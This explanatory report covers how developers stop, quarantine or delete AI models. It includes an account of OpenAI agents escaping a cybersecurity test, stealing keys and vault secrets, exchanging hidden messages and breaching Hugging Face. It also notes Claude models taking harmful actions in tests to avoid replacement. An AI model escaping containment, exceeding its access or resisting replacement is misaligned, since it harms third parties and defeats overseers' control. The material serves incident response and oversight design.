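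| Set the declared number of replicas to zero | The running service | Anyone with the right access can raise the number again |
| Block the model store and decryption keys | New replicas | Replicas that already have the weights |
| Stop training and evaluation jobs | Copies in the research cluster | Saved checkpoints |
| Repeat all of this at partner clouds | Replicas on partners' servers | Copies that neither company controls |

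Cancelling a session has to include cancelling its saved state, because a serving system like Shi and colleagues' can resubmit an interrupted request. Ending the request alone might only delay it.

To revoke an agent's credentials, someone has to know which ones it has. The NCSC's list includes API keys (which identify a program to a service), permissions to act through a person's account, keys for logging in to servers, and sessions that are already logged in. Revoking credentials is easier if they expire quickly and each agent has its own, because revoking a key that 500 agents share interrupts all 500.

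If agents and the inference service run on separate networks, as the NCSC recommends, one firewall rule can cut the link between them. This stops every agent that the developer hosts without affecting people who use the chat service. The developer can't change the network on a customer's premises, but requests from agents that run there usually list the tools that the model may use, so the proxy can reject any request with such a list. A determined customer could get around this by describing the tools in ordinary text.

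OpenAI announced a partial stop of this kind in September 2026, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. As worded, the pause didn't cover inference without tools. A model without tools can still suggest a harmful command, but a person has to run it.

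An endpoint is an address that programs send requests to. One model may have several, such as one each for the chat app, business customers and an early-access programme. The developer has to close all of them, and even then its own staff may be able to reach the replicas from inside its network.

Stopping the model also means stopping training and evaluation jobs, because their inference engines run the same model, often with tools and fewer safeguards. Operators don't need to wait for a final checkpoint. If our developer saves every 19 minutes, an immediate stop loses at most 19 minutes of work on 3,800 GPUs, which is about 1,200 GPU-hours or $2,400.

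The table lists partner clouds last because that step extends the stop to another company's servers. The developer should still contact its partners at the start, since finding someone at a partner company with the right access may take longer than all the work on the developer's own servers.

### Why killed replicas come back

Suppose an operator kills all 100 of our developer's replicas at once. The orchestrator detects that none are running and starts 100 new ones to match the declared number. If each takes about four minutes to start, the service is back within five minutes. The orchestrator responds to a deliberate shutdown the same way it responds to a mass failure, unless someone changes the declared number.

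Even setting the number of running copies to zero may not last. Many services have an autoscaler, a program that raises the number when requests increase, and some have a deployment tool that regularly resets it to the value in a configuration file. If an operator enters zero but the value in the file is still 100, the tool will restore the 100 at its next check. The operator has to change the file and switch off the autoscaler first.

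The same weights may also be running under other names, for example in idle services like Ant Group's. An operator who searches for the main service by name would miss these copies. It's safer to search for the fingerprint of the weights file and to include instances in sleep mode.

As a second barrier, the operator can block the decryption keys, so that any new replica the orchestrator starts can't read the weights. This step normally comes after the number of replicas has gone to zero, because it doesn't affect replicas that are already running. But if an intruder may control the orchestrator, the operator should block the keys first, so that any replica that stops can't load the weights again.

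Replicas are supposed to finish their current requests before they shut down. In an emergency the operator should shut them down without waiting, because an agent's last request could contain the instruction that does the damage.

The orchestrator can also fail when operators need it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* describes how a new monitoring service at OpenAI overloaded the control plane of Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator. The outage began four minutes after engineers deployed the service. The control plane receives and carries out orders, so while it is down, nobody can set the number of replicas to zero, and those already running can keep running. The developer therefore needs a way to stop them without the orchestrator, such as blocking their traffic at the network switches or cutting the power.

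### What keeps running after the model stops

Once every replica has stopped, the model produces no more text, but programs and people can still act on instructions it has already sent. Before the shutdown, an agent might have started a script that deletes files, scheduled a job for midnight, rented a server or sent an email asking someone to make a payment.

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), responders shut down six groups of containers that agents had created on OpenAI's network. They also removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to leave messages for one another. All of these could have remained after the model was shut down, and some access tokens that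 the agents had obtained were valid for a year.

Another model can also use what the first one left behind. The agents in the first group had stolen a signing key from OpenAI's package server, the internal service from which test machines downloaded software. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found the key material, and code for using it, in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read. They used it to create a new administrator credential. Revoking the old credentials wouldn't have prevented this, because someone with the signing key can create new ones. Responders have to replace the key and search shared storage for files that agents have left there.

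The harness can also keep running with another company's model. If the developer controls the harness, it should stop the harness before the replicas. Otherwise, it has to ask the customer to stop the harness and rely on the revoked credentials to limit the damage in the meantime.

Outsiders can help if they know whom to contact. The NCSC advises organisations to make it as easy as possible for others to trace their agents' activity to its source, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. An agent that has broken its rules may also hide its origin, so this works better for accidents than for deliberate attacks.

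### How Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

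The government hadn't ordered a general shutdown, but Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign nationals from other users. An ordinary account shows an email address and payment details, which don't establish citizenship. With business accounts, the developer may not know who the users are, because one API key can serve hundreds of employees or a product with thousands of users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concludes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers need to consider controls that establish nationality. The same problem would arise with an order about a particular country, profession or age group, because a developer can cut off a group only if it already records which users belong to it.

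Anthropic carried out the order within about a day. Bloomberg Government's updated article, published 24 hours after the order arrived, describes access as already shut off. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers whose agents used Fable 5 could have switched to another Claude model by changing a setting. Switching was compatible with the order, which covered two particular models, but it would have been a serious problem if the purpose had been to stop a particular agent.

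It is harder to judge whether the shutdown was justified. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to other models would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but by its account the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders couldn't weigh the government's evidence.

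Anthropic restored access around 30 June, about 18 days after the order. Training our example model again would take 74 days, so the quick return is strong evidence that Anthropic had kept the weights and withdrawn only access to them. Keeping the weights made the suspension easy to reverse once the dispute was settled. It also meant that the suspension did not reduce the risk of theft and that Anthropic could have restarted the models at any time.

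After a withdrawal like this, the developer should check every route that used to reach the model. Early-access customers and partner clouds may have their own endpoints or names for it, so some users could keep access after the main endpoint closes. The developer can send a test request through each route from the kind of account that used to have access. It can also count the tokens that replicas produce after the cutoff, since any output means someone is still using the model.

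### Detection, decision and execution at OpenAI

The time needed to stop a model has three parts:

time to stop = time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the decision

OpenAI had trouble with all three in the Hugging Face incident.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI, but on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over the package server, and take it offline |
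| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11 July | Agents get into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruders |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert reaches OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and blocks the test from running |
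| 23 July | OpenAI's teams report all jobs using the main model's family shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference related to the model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint |

On 27 June, the monitoring tool detected a program scanning the research network for ways into other machines. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. They could have stopped the test then, two weeks before anything happened to Hugging Face, but wrongly let it continue.

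Eight days later, responders removed a shared credential, blocked the known routes of attack and rebuilt the package server, but they didn't deal with the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says that the leaders of the response didn't know about the message exchange or understand why it mattered, although another internal team had seen signs of it in late May. The tests resumed with the same model, and within about a day its agents found a new way out. A restart therefore needs a separate decision by people who know why the agents acted as they did.

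Detection failed next. The alert on 19 July came nearly eleven and a half days after the agents returned to the internet. By then Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion, ended it and announced it. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The two companies linked the intrusion to the agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of them.

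Responders began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. They probably spent most of this time investigating the alert and deciding what to do, although OpenAI's timeline doesn't give separate figures. During the delay, at 14:43, the agents read 956 secrets from the vault where OpenAI kept passwords and keys. By 16:00 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. At 17:34, three minutes before the first test stopped, an agent solved its assigned task.

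OpenAI was also slow to carry out the shutdown. It took until 23 July to shut down the jobs that used the model's family and lock down the weights, and the last checkpoint ran until 29 July. OpenAI says that checkpoint had little traffic, which may be why nobody noticed it. An up-to-date inventory of every running copy would have helped more than a faster shutdown command.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research carried out an independent review, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the decision of 27 June and the response from 19 July onwards.

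### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what responders must do when they are unsure. Its monitoring systems examine the reasoning that models write as they work and the actions they take, and page staff at any hour if they find something severe. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that responders then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

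On 27 June, responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause it because the network scan was real. A pause at 12:33 on 19 July would have come more than two hours before the agents opened the vault.

That assumes responders would have known what to pause. The alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity by accounts connected to the package server, and OpenAI only later linked that activity to the cybersecurity test. To follow a rule about deciding quickly, responders need a tool that shows which jobs are behind an alert and can stop them together. OpenAI is building one that can find and halt tests by type of job, agent or task.

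Thirty minutes is also a long time for agents. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, an average of about 80 every half hour. Even if OpenAI's monitoring systems meet the company's goal, they may take up to another 30 minutes to notify anyone, so an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. Agents could take about 160 actions in that hour at the average rate, but they don't work at a steady rate and could take many more in a busy hour.

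A few actions can be enough to cause harm before a model is paused. On 11 July at 04:35, an agent uploaded a specially made dataset to Hugging Face. By 04:38, a Hugging Face server had opened it and returned confidential settings. At 05:04, the stolen credentials were on the agents' message board, where any of the other agents could use them. If an alert had gone out at the upload and responders had used their full 30 minutes, the pause would have come at 05:05, a minute after the credentials were shared.

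An earlier alert would have helped more than a shorter deadline. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents had spent days discussing their plans in writing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new kind of misbehaviour. Agents might also write less about their plans in future.

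In the fastest incidents, a program has to stop the model. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems, and it is working on a system that would end a test if nobody responded to an alert. After the recent incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for real-time oversight and warned that detecting incidents afterwards won't be enough.

### What false alarms cost

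Automatic shutdown works only if false alarms do little harm. Suppose customers run 200,000 agent sessions a day on our developer's service, and the monitoring system wrongly flags 0.1% of them, which is 200 false alarms a day, or 1,400 a week. If one session a week is dangerous and the system catches it, only one alert in about 1,400 is real.

If each alert paused a single session for 30 minutes, customers would lose 100 hours of agents' work a day, spread over 200,000 sessions, and most customers would never notice. If each alert closed the whole service for 30 minutes, the closures would add up to 100 hours a day, so the service would never be open. An alert this unreliable can therefore justify automatically pausing one session, but not automatically shutting down the whole service.

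Staff time is another limit. Spending 30 minutes on each of the 200 daily alerts would take 100 working hours, or 12 to 13 people on eight-hour shifts. A developer with fewer people would have to ignore some alerts or check them too quickly, and could easily miss the one real alert. It would do better to have the system respond to most alerts with a short automatic pause, and page people only when several alerts point to the same agent or an agent has got past a security boundary.

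The NCSC takes a similar view of automation in cyber defence. It recommends estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the least risky first, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. These actions often involve advising a person rather than changing a system directly. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's technology chief for architecture, warned that more research is needed to prove that apparently low-risk actions are in fact low-risk.

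Pausing an agent can cause harm if it interrupts a task. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records could leave some in the old system and some in the new one. The harness's log would help someone finish or undo the work later. The harness could also let the agent complete a short, approved operation before the pause takes effect. It shouldn't do that for an agent suspected of an attack, because the operation might be part of the attack.

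Wider stops cause more disruption and are harder to undo. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and some of them presumably depended on it for work that couldn't wait 18 days. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It reported significant costs and delays to its research. With consequences like these, someone who has to decide during an incident whether to stop a model will probably choose to wait, so the developer should settle in advance what evidence calls for each measure.

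### Protecting the stop mechanism from attackers

Anyone who gains control of the stop mechanism can shut down the service or prevent the developer from doing so. This was a realistic danger at OpenAI, where the secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials, but it now advises defenders to assume that models may attack the systems meant to control them.

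The stop mechanism should therefore have its own accounts and network, and its credentials shouldn't be in a vault that agents or research jobs can reach. It should have only the powers it needs to cancel sessions, close endpoints and refuse keys, and shouldn't be able to read the weights or start new replicas. An intruder who takes it over can then interrupt the service but can't steal the model.

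The developer also has to decide how many people must agree to a stop. The NCSC's earlier advice, from May 2026, was to settle before deployment who can stop an agent if something goes wrong, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Suppose two people are on call, each has a 90% chance of responding within five minutes, and each person's account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. If we assume that these chances are independent, the results are:

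| Rule | Chance of a stop within five minutes | Chance that a thief can order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Either person can order a stop | 99% | About 2% a year |
| Both must agree | 81% | 0.01% a year |

Requiring both people to approve a stop would nearly eliminate malicious stops, but it would delay almost one real stop in five. For most services the delays are worse, because they might let an agent do permanent damage, while the developer can end the outage from a malicious stop fairly quickly. So one person should be able to stop the model, and two should have to approve a restart. A developer whose customers include hospitals or power companies might reasonably require two people to shut down the entire service, as long as one can still cut off all the agents.

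This reasoning depends on the stop being reversible. If the same mechanism could delete the weights, an attacker with one stolen account could destroy months of training, so deletion needs a separate procedure with more approvals.

An attacker might also block the stop order on its way to the replicas. The developer can guard against this with expiring permissions, like those suggested earlier for replicas at a customer's site. If each permission lasts ten minutes, replicas cut off from the stop order shut down within ten minutes, but an outage of the permission service lasting longer than that would shut down every replica. Hour-long permissions would give engineers more time to repair the service, but replicas that are cut off could keep running for up to an hour.

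## Keeping, sealing or deleting the weights after a shutdown

After every replica has stopped, the developer still has the weights and must decide what to do with them. It has four options:

- leave the weights in the model store, where the orchestrator can load them again
- quarantine them, which means keeping them but removing every ordinary route by which anyone could load and run them
- archive them offline, on encrypted drives or tapes with no network connection
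- delete them

The times in the table are rough estimates for our example model.

| Option | Time to restore service | Who could still misuse the weights | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave loadable | Minutes | Anyone who can start a replica, or a thief with that person's account | Everything, unless someone overwrites it |
| Quarantine | Hours to days | The few people who control the sealed storage and its keys | Everything, and investigators can run the model in an isolated lab |
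| Offline archive | Days to weeks | Someone who gets both the drives and the key | Everything, if the drives and software still work |
| Delete | About 74 days of retraining, for a similar model | Nobody, if no copy survives | Logs and transcripts only |

A quarantine needs technical controls, because a "do not use" label on a file doesn't prevent anyone from using it. The developer moves the weights to separate storage with its own accounts, encrypts them with a new key and deletes the old copies. It also configures the key service to deny requests from ordinary replicas.

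An offline archive should hold the weights, the serving image, and some test prompts with the model's original answers. Loading the archive on an isolated machine every year or two would show whether it still works.

### How OpenAI sealed the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI wrote in its August summary that it had quarantined the weights of IM1, an internal research model that carried out most of the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026. IM1 was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a few staff used it.

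According to the technical report, after OpenAI locked down the weights of IM1's family, it isolated the checkpoints in restricted storage, removed "available copies" from their original research locations and began rekeying the checkpoints, which normally means encrypting them again with new keys. Rekeying was a sensible precaution after the agents had read secrets from OpenAI's vault, but anyone who had already taken an encrypted copy and its old key could still open that copy.

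On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. This may have been true of IM1 itself, but OpenAI didn't find the last running checkpoint in the same model family until the next day. A quarantine leaves much of the danger in place if it misses a closely related model.

OpenAI can still run the models. Its report says the company will approve each use separately and restrict the model's environment, network access and prompts. The report doesn't say who can unlock the storage or how long the quarantine will last, and no outsider has publicly confirmed that the quarantine covers every copy.

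### What the weights are still good for

Investigators can learn what a model did from its logs, but they need its weights to test what it would do under other conditions. OpenAI reviewed records of millions of earlier runs and found that attempts to probe its infrastructure had become more common during one of the training runs behind IM1. It could have learned this even after deleting the weights. But OpenAI needed a working model when it built a new test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions.

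Outside investigators need the weights too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on evidence from a total of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data. To find out when a behaviour first appeared, investigators would also need checkpoints saved during training, so the developer should suspend routine deletion of old checkpoints as soon as an investigation begins.

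Researchers who want to repeat an older result need the original weights as well, because retraining would produce a somewhat different model.

Keeping the weights is also cheap. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, our example's 2.1 TB file costs $42 a month to keep, while training the model again would cost about $13 million. Keeping the model in service is much more expensive than storing it. A single replica on eight GPUs, at $2 per GPU-hour, costs about $140,000 a year.

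### Anthropic's promise to preserve its models

This difference in cost helps explain a promise that Anthropic made in November 2025. It committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It didn't promise to keep them in service. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists four drawbacks of retiring models:

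- In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse.
- Some users value a particular model even after a more capable one comes out.
- Researchers can still learn from old models.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of the four.

Preserving a model's weights benefits research most. It helps users only if Anthropic later makes the model available again. Its effect on shutdown avoidance is uncertain, because a model would have to know about the promise to preserve its weights and believe it. Claude Opus 4 also argued more strongly for its continued existence when its replacement didn't share its values, and preserving the old weights doesn't change which model replaces it.

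The moral argument for keeping the weights depends on what would have interests, such as the model as a whole or each instance of it. *Model Weight Preservation* describes the commitment to keep weights as a good precedent but doubts that it helps models directly. *Model Weight Preservation is not enough* argues that if models might be conscious, developers should also preserve individual instances, meaning every chat history. Our example service produces 4 MB of text a second, or 126 TB of answers a year, which is 60 times the size of the weights file. Keeping every chat would also mean storing users' private conversations indefinitely, possibly against their wishes. Preserving the weights at least lets people run the model again if they later learn more about its moral status.

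The original announcement lists no exceptions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character the company wants the model to have, repeats the promise but allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement. The promise also doesn't cover models that the company neither releases nor uses much internally, so it probably wouldn't cover a research prototype with only a few users, as IM1 was at OpenAI.

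Anthropic has since gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. Anthropic explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it isn't promising this for every model, because the cost rises with each one it serves. The original promise to preserve weights already went beyond anything thezvi had seen from other developers, according to *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. At least one bill would legally require preservation.

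### When keeping the weights is too risky

As long as a copy exists, someone can steal it or start it again. If a quarantined copy has a 0.1% chance of theft each year, the chance over 20 years is about 2%. For most retired models this risk matters little, because a thief would get an obsolete product. If the cost of training an equally good model falls by three quarters each year, a replacement for our $13 million example would cost about $13,000 after five years.

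Deletion can be the better choice for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If its theft would cause $1 billion of harm, a 0.1% annual chance of theft is an expected loss of $1 million a year. If the developer has a 5% chance of ever needing the weights again, keeping them saves an expected $650,000 in retraining costs. On these invented numbers, the expected loss exceeds the saving within a year, so deletion is better unless investigators still have a lot to learn from the model. The benefit of deletion shrinks once other people can train or download something equally dangerous.

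Before release, developers can often take the less drastic step of holding a model back. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A delay leaves time to improve the model's safeguards, but the developer has to protect the weights in the meantime.

### When a regulator orders deletion

A developer may also have no legal right to keep a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, settled with Everalbum, which made the photo app Ever. The FTC said Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop face recognition without proper consent. The settlement appears to be the first in which the FTC required a company to delete both improperly obtained data and the technology built from it, according to Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021).

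The order covered "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the biometric information Everalbum had collected from Ever's users. Everalbum had 90 days to delete or destroy them. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", as quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*. He pointed out that the commission had previously let companies that broke data protection law keep their algorithms.

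Compliance depended heavily on the company's own word. In January 2022 Everalbum, by then called Paravision, sent the FTC a report confirming the deletion. The law firm Mintz (2024) concludes from this report that FTC orders have led to the destruction of algorithms, although the report shows only that the company told a regulator it had destroyed them. A false report could bring heavy penalties, which is a good reason to believe it, but nothing in Mintz's account suggests that anyone searched for leftover copies.

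By January 2024 the FTC had used the same remedy in three more settlements, with WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo, with Edmodo, and with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The Rite Aid case concerned discriminatory use of facial surveillance, and *FTC's Rite Aid Order* describes the case as the first to extend the remedy to third parties. A developer may therefore have to trace copies and derivatives it has given to other companies.

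If our developer trained its large language model on thousands of datasets and had no right to use one of them, the words "in whole or in part" could cover the whole model. Developers have no reliable way to remove one dataset's influence from finished weights, so ours would have to delete the model and train a new one without that data, which could be very expensive. A 90-day deadline would leave just enough time for the 74-day run if 3,800 GPUs were available.

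### Finding the copies

Before deleting anything, the developer has to stop the systems that make copies. Otherwise, backup software may restore a deleted file, or a training job may save another checkpoint. The developer then works through the inventory, including backups, storage snapshots, deleted-items folders, server disks, sleeping instances, partner clouds and drives in safes.

A search for a weight file's fingerprint finds only exact copies. Rounding the weights to 8 bits or splitting the file into shards produces files with new fingerprints, so the team should also look for very large files and check the logs for anyone who read the originals. The search has to cover saved optimizer states too, since they usually include the master copy of the weights.

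The developer also needs to decide which derivatives to delete. Compressed and fine-tuned versions keep most of the original model's abilities. An adapter, a small file of changes to apply to a model, is useless without the original. A distilled model contains none of the original's weights but may have learned the behaviour that caused the shutdown. If a court ordered the deletion, the developer has to delete the derivatives the order covers. Otherwise, it should choose according to the danger it wants to remove.

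Even a careful search can miss a copy. Suppose our developer has 24 stored copies (three of the release file and 21 checkpoints) and has a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 24 is 0.99²⁴, or about 79%, so there is about a 21% chance that it misses at least one. This is a strong reason to limit copying from the start.

### Overwriting files and destroying keys

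Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the disk's index. The data stays on the disk until something else uses the space, and recovery software may be able to read it. On a traditional hard disk, the developer can remove the data by overwriting the whole file. Solid-state drives spread writes across their memory cells to reduce wear, so new data may go to different cells and leave the old data intact. The developer should erase these drives with the manufacturer's secure-erase command or physically destroy them. On a rented cloud server, the developer can't control which physical cells the data occupies and has to rely on the provider.

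If the developer encrypted the weights, it can destroy the key instead. The key is much easier to erase than 309 TB of checkpoints, and destroying it also deals with encrypted backups that the team forgot. This works only if:

- Nobody ever saved a readable copy of the weights to a disk.
- No replica, running or asleep, still has the weights or the key in memory.
- The developer destroys every copy of the key, including backups and any copy inside a key service.
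- Every encrypted copy of the weights depends on a key that the developer is destroying.
- The encryption remains unbroken for as long as the weights could do harm.

Each model should have its own key. If ten models share one, destroying it makes the other nine unreadable too.

The three-of-five split suggested earlier also makes destroying the key more reliable. Destroying three parts is enough, though the developer should destroy all five in case someone made a secret copy. Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of having kept a copy of their part. A thief would need copies from at least three holders, and the chance that at least three kept one is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for an undivided key with one holder.

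Few developers will meet the first condition for every checkpoint, because training clusters handle readable weights and researchers sometimes save copies. Developers should therefore destroy the key and erase every copy they can find.

### What an outsider can verify

An inspector can confirm that the developer destroyed a particular copy of the weights. The inspector first checks that the file is the model by running it on a few hundred prompts and comparing the answers with records from the live service. The developer then erases or shreds the drive while the inspector watches.

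An inspector can't confirm that no other copy exists. Copying a file doesn't change the original, so the original doesn't show how many copies have been made. Another copy could be on a pocket-sized drive anywhere in the world, and an encrypted copy looks like random data.

An inspector who searches for a hidden copy and finds nothing can still lower the estimated chance that one exists. Suppose the inspector initially puts that chance at 10%, then searches 80% of the places where a copy could be and finds nothing. The remaining chance is 0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2.2%. Complete access logs, records of outgoing data and interviews with staff could lower it further. But logs can't rule out a copy made by bypassing the logging system, and a dishonest developer could alter them.

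The developer's own managers face the same problem on a smaller scale, because an employee may have made a copy without telling them. An honest statement after deletion would list the copies and keys the developer destroyed and describe how it searched for others, without claiming that the model no longer exists anywhere.

### Choosing what to do

Since deletion can't be undone, quarantine is usually the best first step, even when the developer expects to delete the weights later. One person should be able to order a quarantine, as with any reversible stop. Deletion should require the extra approvals and also a waiting period, unless a legal deadline leaves no time to wait. The developer's lawyers also need to check whether it has to preserve the weights as evidence, because deleting them during an investigation could be illegal.

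| Situation | First step | What to do with the weights later | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retirement | Close the service and remove copies from servers | Archive the final weights offline and delete most checkpoints | Keep the model loadable if customers may need it back quickly |
| Security breach | Quarantine the affected copies, preserve the logs and change the keys | Return to service from a copy with a valid signature and fingerprint, after closing the intruder's route | Keep the model offline if the intruder may have changed every copy |
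| Dangerous model | Quarantine the whole family, including derivatives | Investigate, then restore with better safeguards, archive or delete | Delete sooner if theft would be catastrophic and the investigation can manage without the weights |
| Court or regulator's order | Read exactly what the order covers and quarantine all of it | Delete the models and derivatives it names by the deadline, and record how | Keep the weights if the order only suspends access, or if another order requires their preservation |

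## Copies outside the developer's control

The developer can stop, seal or delete only the copies of a model that it can reach. Anyone else who has the weights can run the model on their own GPUs, remove its safeguards and pass it on. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a shutdown ability only for models that the developer controls.

Weights can get out in four ways:

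| | How it happens | What the developer knows | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | The developer publishes the weights | When it happened, but not what people do with their copies | Stop publishing and offer a safer version |
| Leak | Someone with permission to hold a copy passes it on | Usually nothing until the copy is public | Ask websites to remove it and trace its source |
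| Theft | Someone takes a copy without permission | Possibly nothing for years | Investigate, and alert police and cloud providers |
| Self-copying | An agent moves the model's weights to another machine | Whatever the network logs show | Find and stop that machine before it makes more copies |

Unauthorised use of a hosted model is a much smaller problem than a copy outside the developer's control. In April 2026, Fortune relayed a report that a group had been using Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems. The report described use of the model, not a copy of its weights, so Anthropic could stop it by revoking the group's access.

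### How LLaMA became public

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could request the weights under a noncommercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved requests case by case. A week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the full set of weights on the anonymous message board 4chan.

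This kind of limited distribution depends on every recipient keeping the weights private. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 researchers, each with a 0.5% chance of passing the weights on. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%.

The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who have downloaded parts of a file send them to others. No central server has to hold the file, so a company can't remove it by contacting one website. At 2 bytes per parameter, the largest LLaMA model takes up 130 GB. A 100-megabit-per-second home connection can download that in about three hours.

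Meta didn't deny the leak. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", according to Boughedda, and asked websites to take the model down. Vice reported that one user's LLaMA repository on the code-sharing site GitHub went offline after Meta called it an unauthorised distribution. The head of Hugging Face, where users had also posted the weights, warned people not to upload them.

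A later and much broader request, Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, led GitHub to act against a network of 403 linked repositories at once. GitHub acted against the whole network because it had more than 100 repositories and Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed its rights as much as the original did.

Meta's takedown requests made LLaMA harder to find on well-known sites and showed businesses that Meta hadn't given them permission to use it. They didn't affect the torrents or the copies people had already downloaded. Meta's legal position was also uncertain, because copyright may not cover model weights, which are numbers set by a training program.

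In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and allowed most commercial uses. The leak may have made that decision easier, but it probably wasn't the only reason, since Meta had already described the first LLaMA as a step towards wider access to AI research.

### Later leaks and a failed recall

In January 2024, a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan and Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed version of an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2. It still did at least as well as Mistral's strongest open model in most early user tests, according to The Decoder.

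The leaked copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace whose copy leaked but can't stop anyone from running it. According to Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024), Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution". He didn't demand that the copy be taken down, and Mistral lost little by this because it already had better models.

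A developer has little time to withdraw an open release. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

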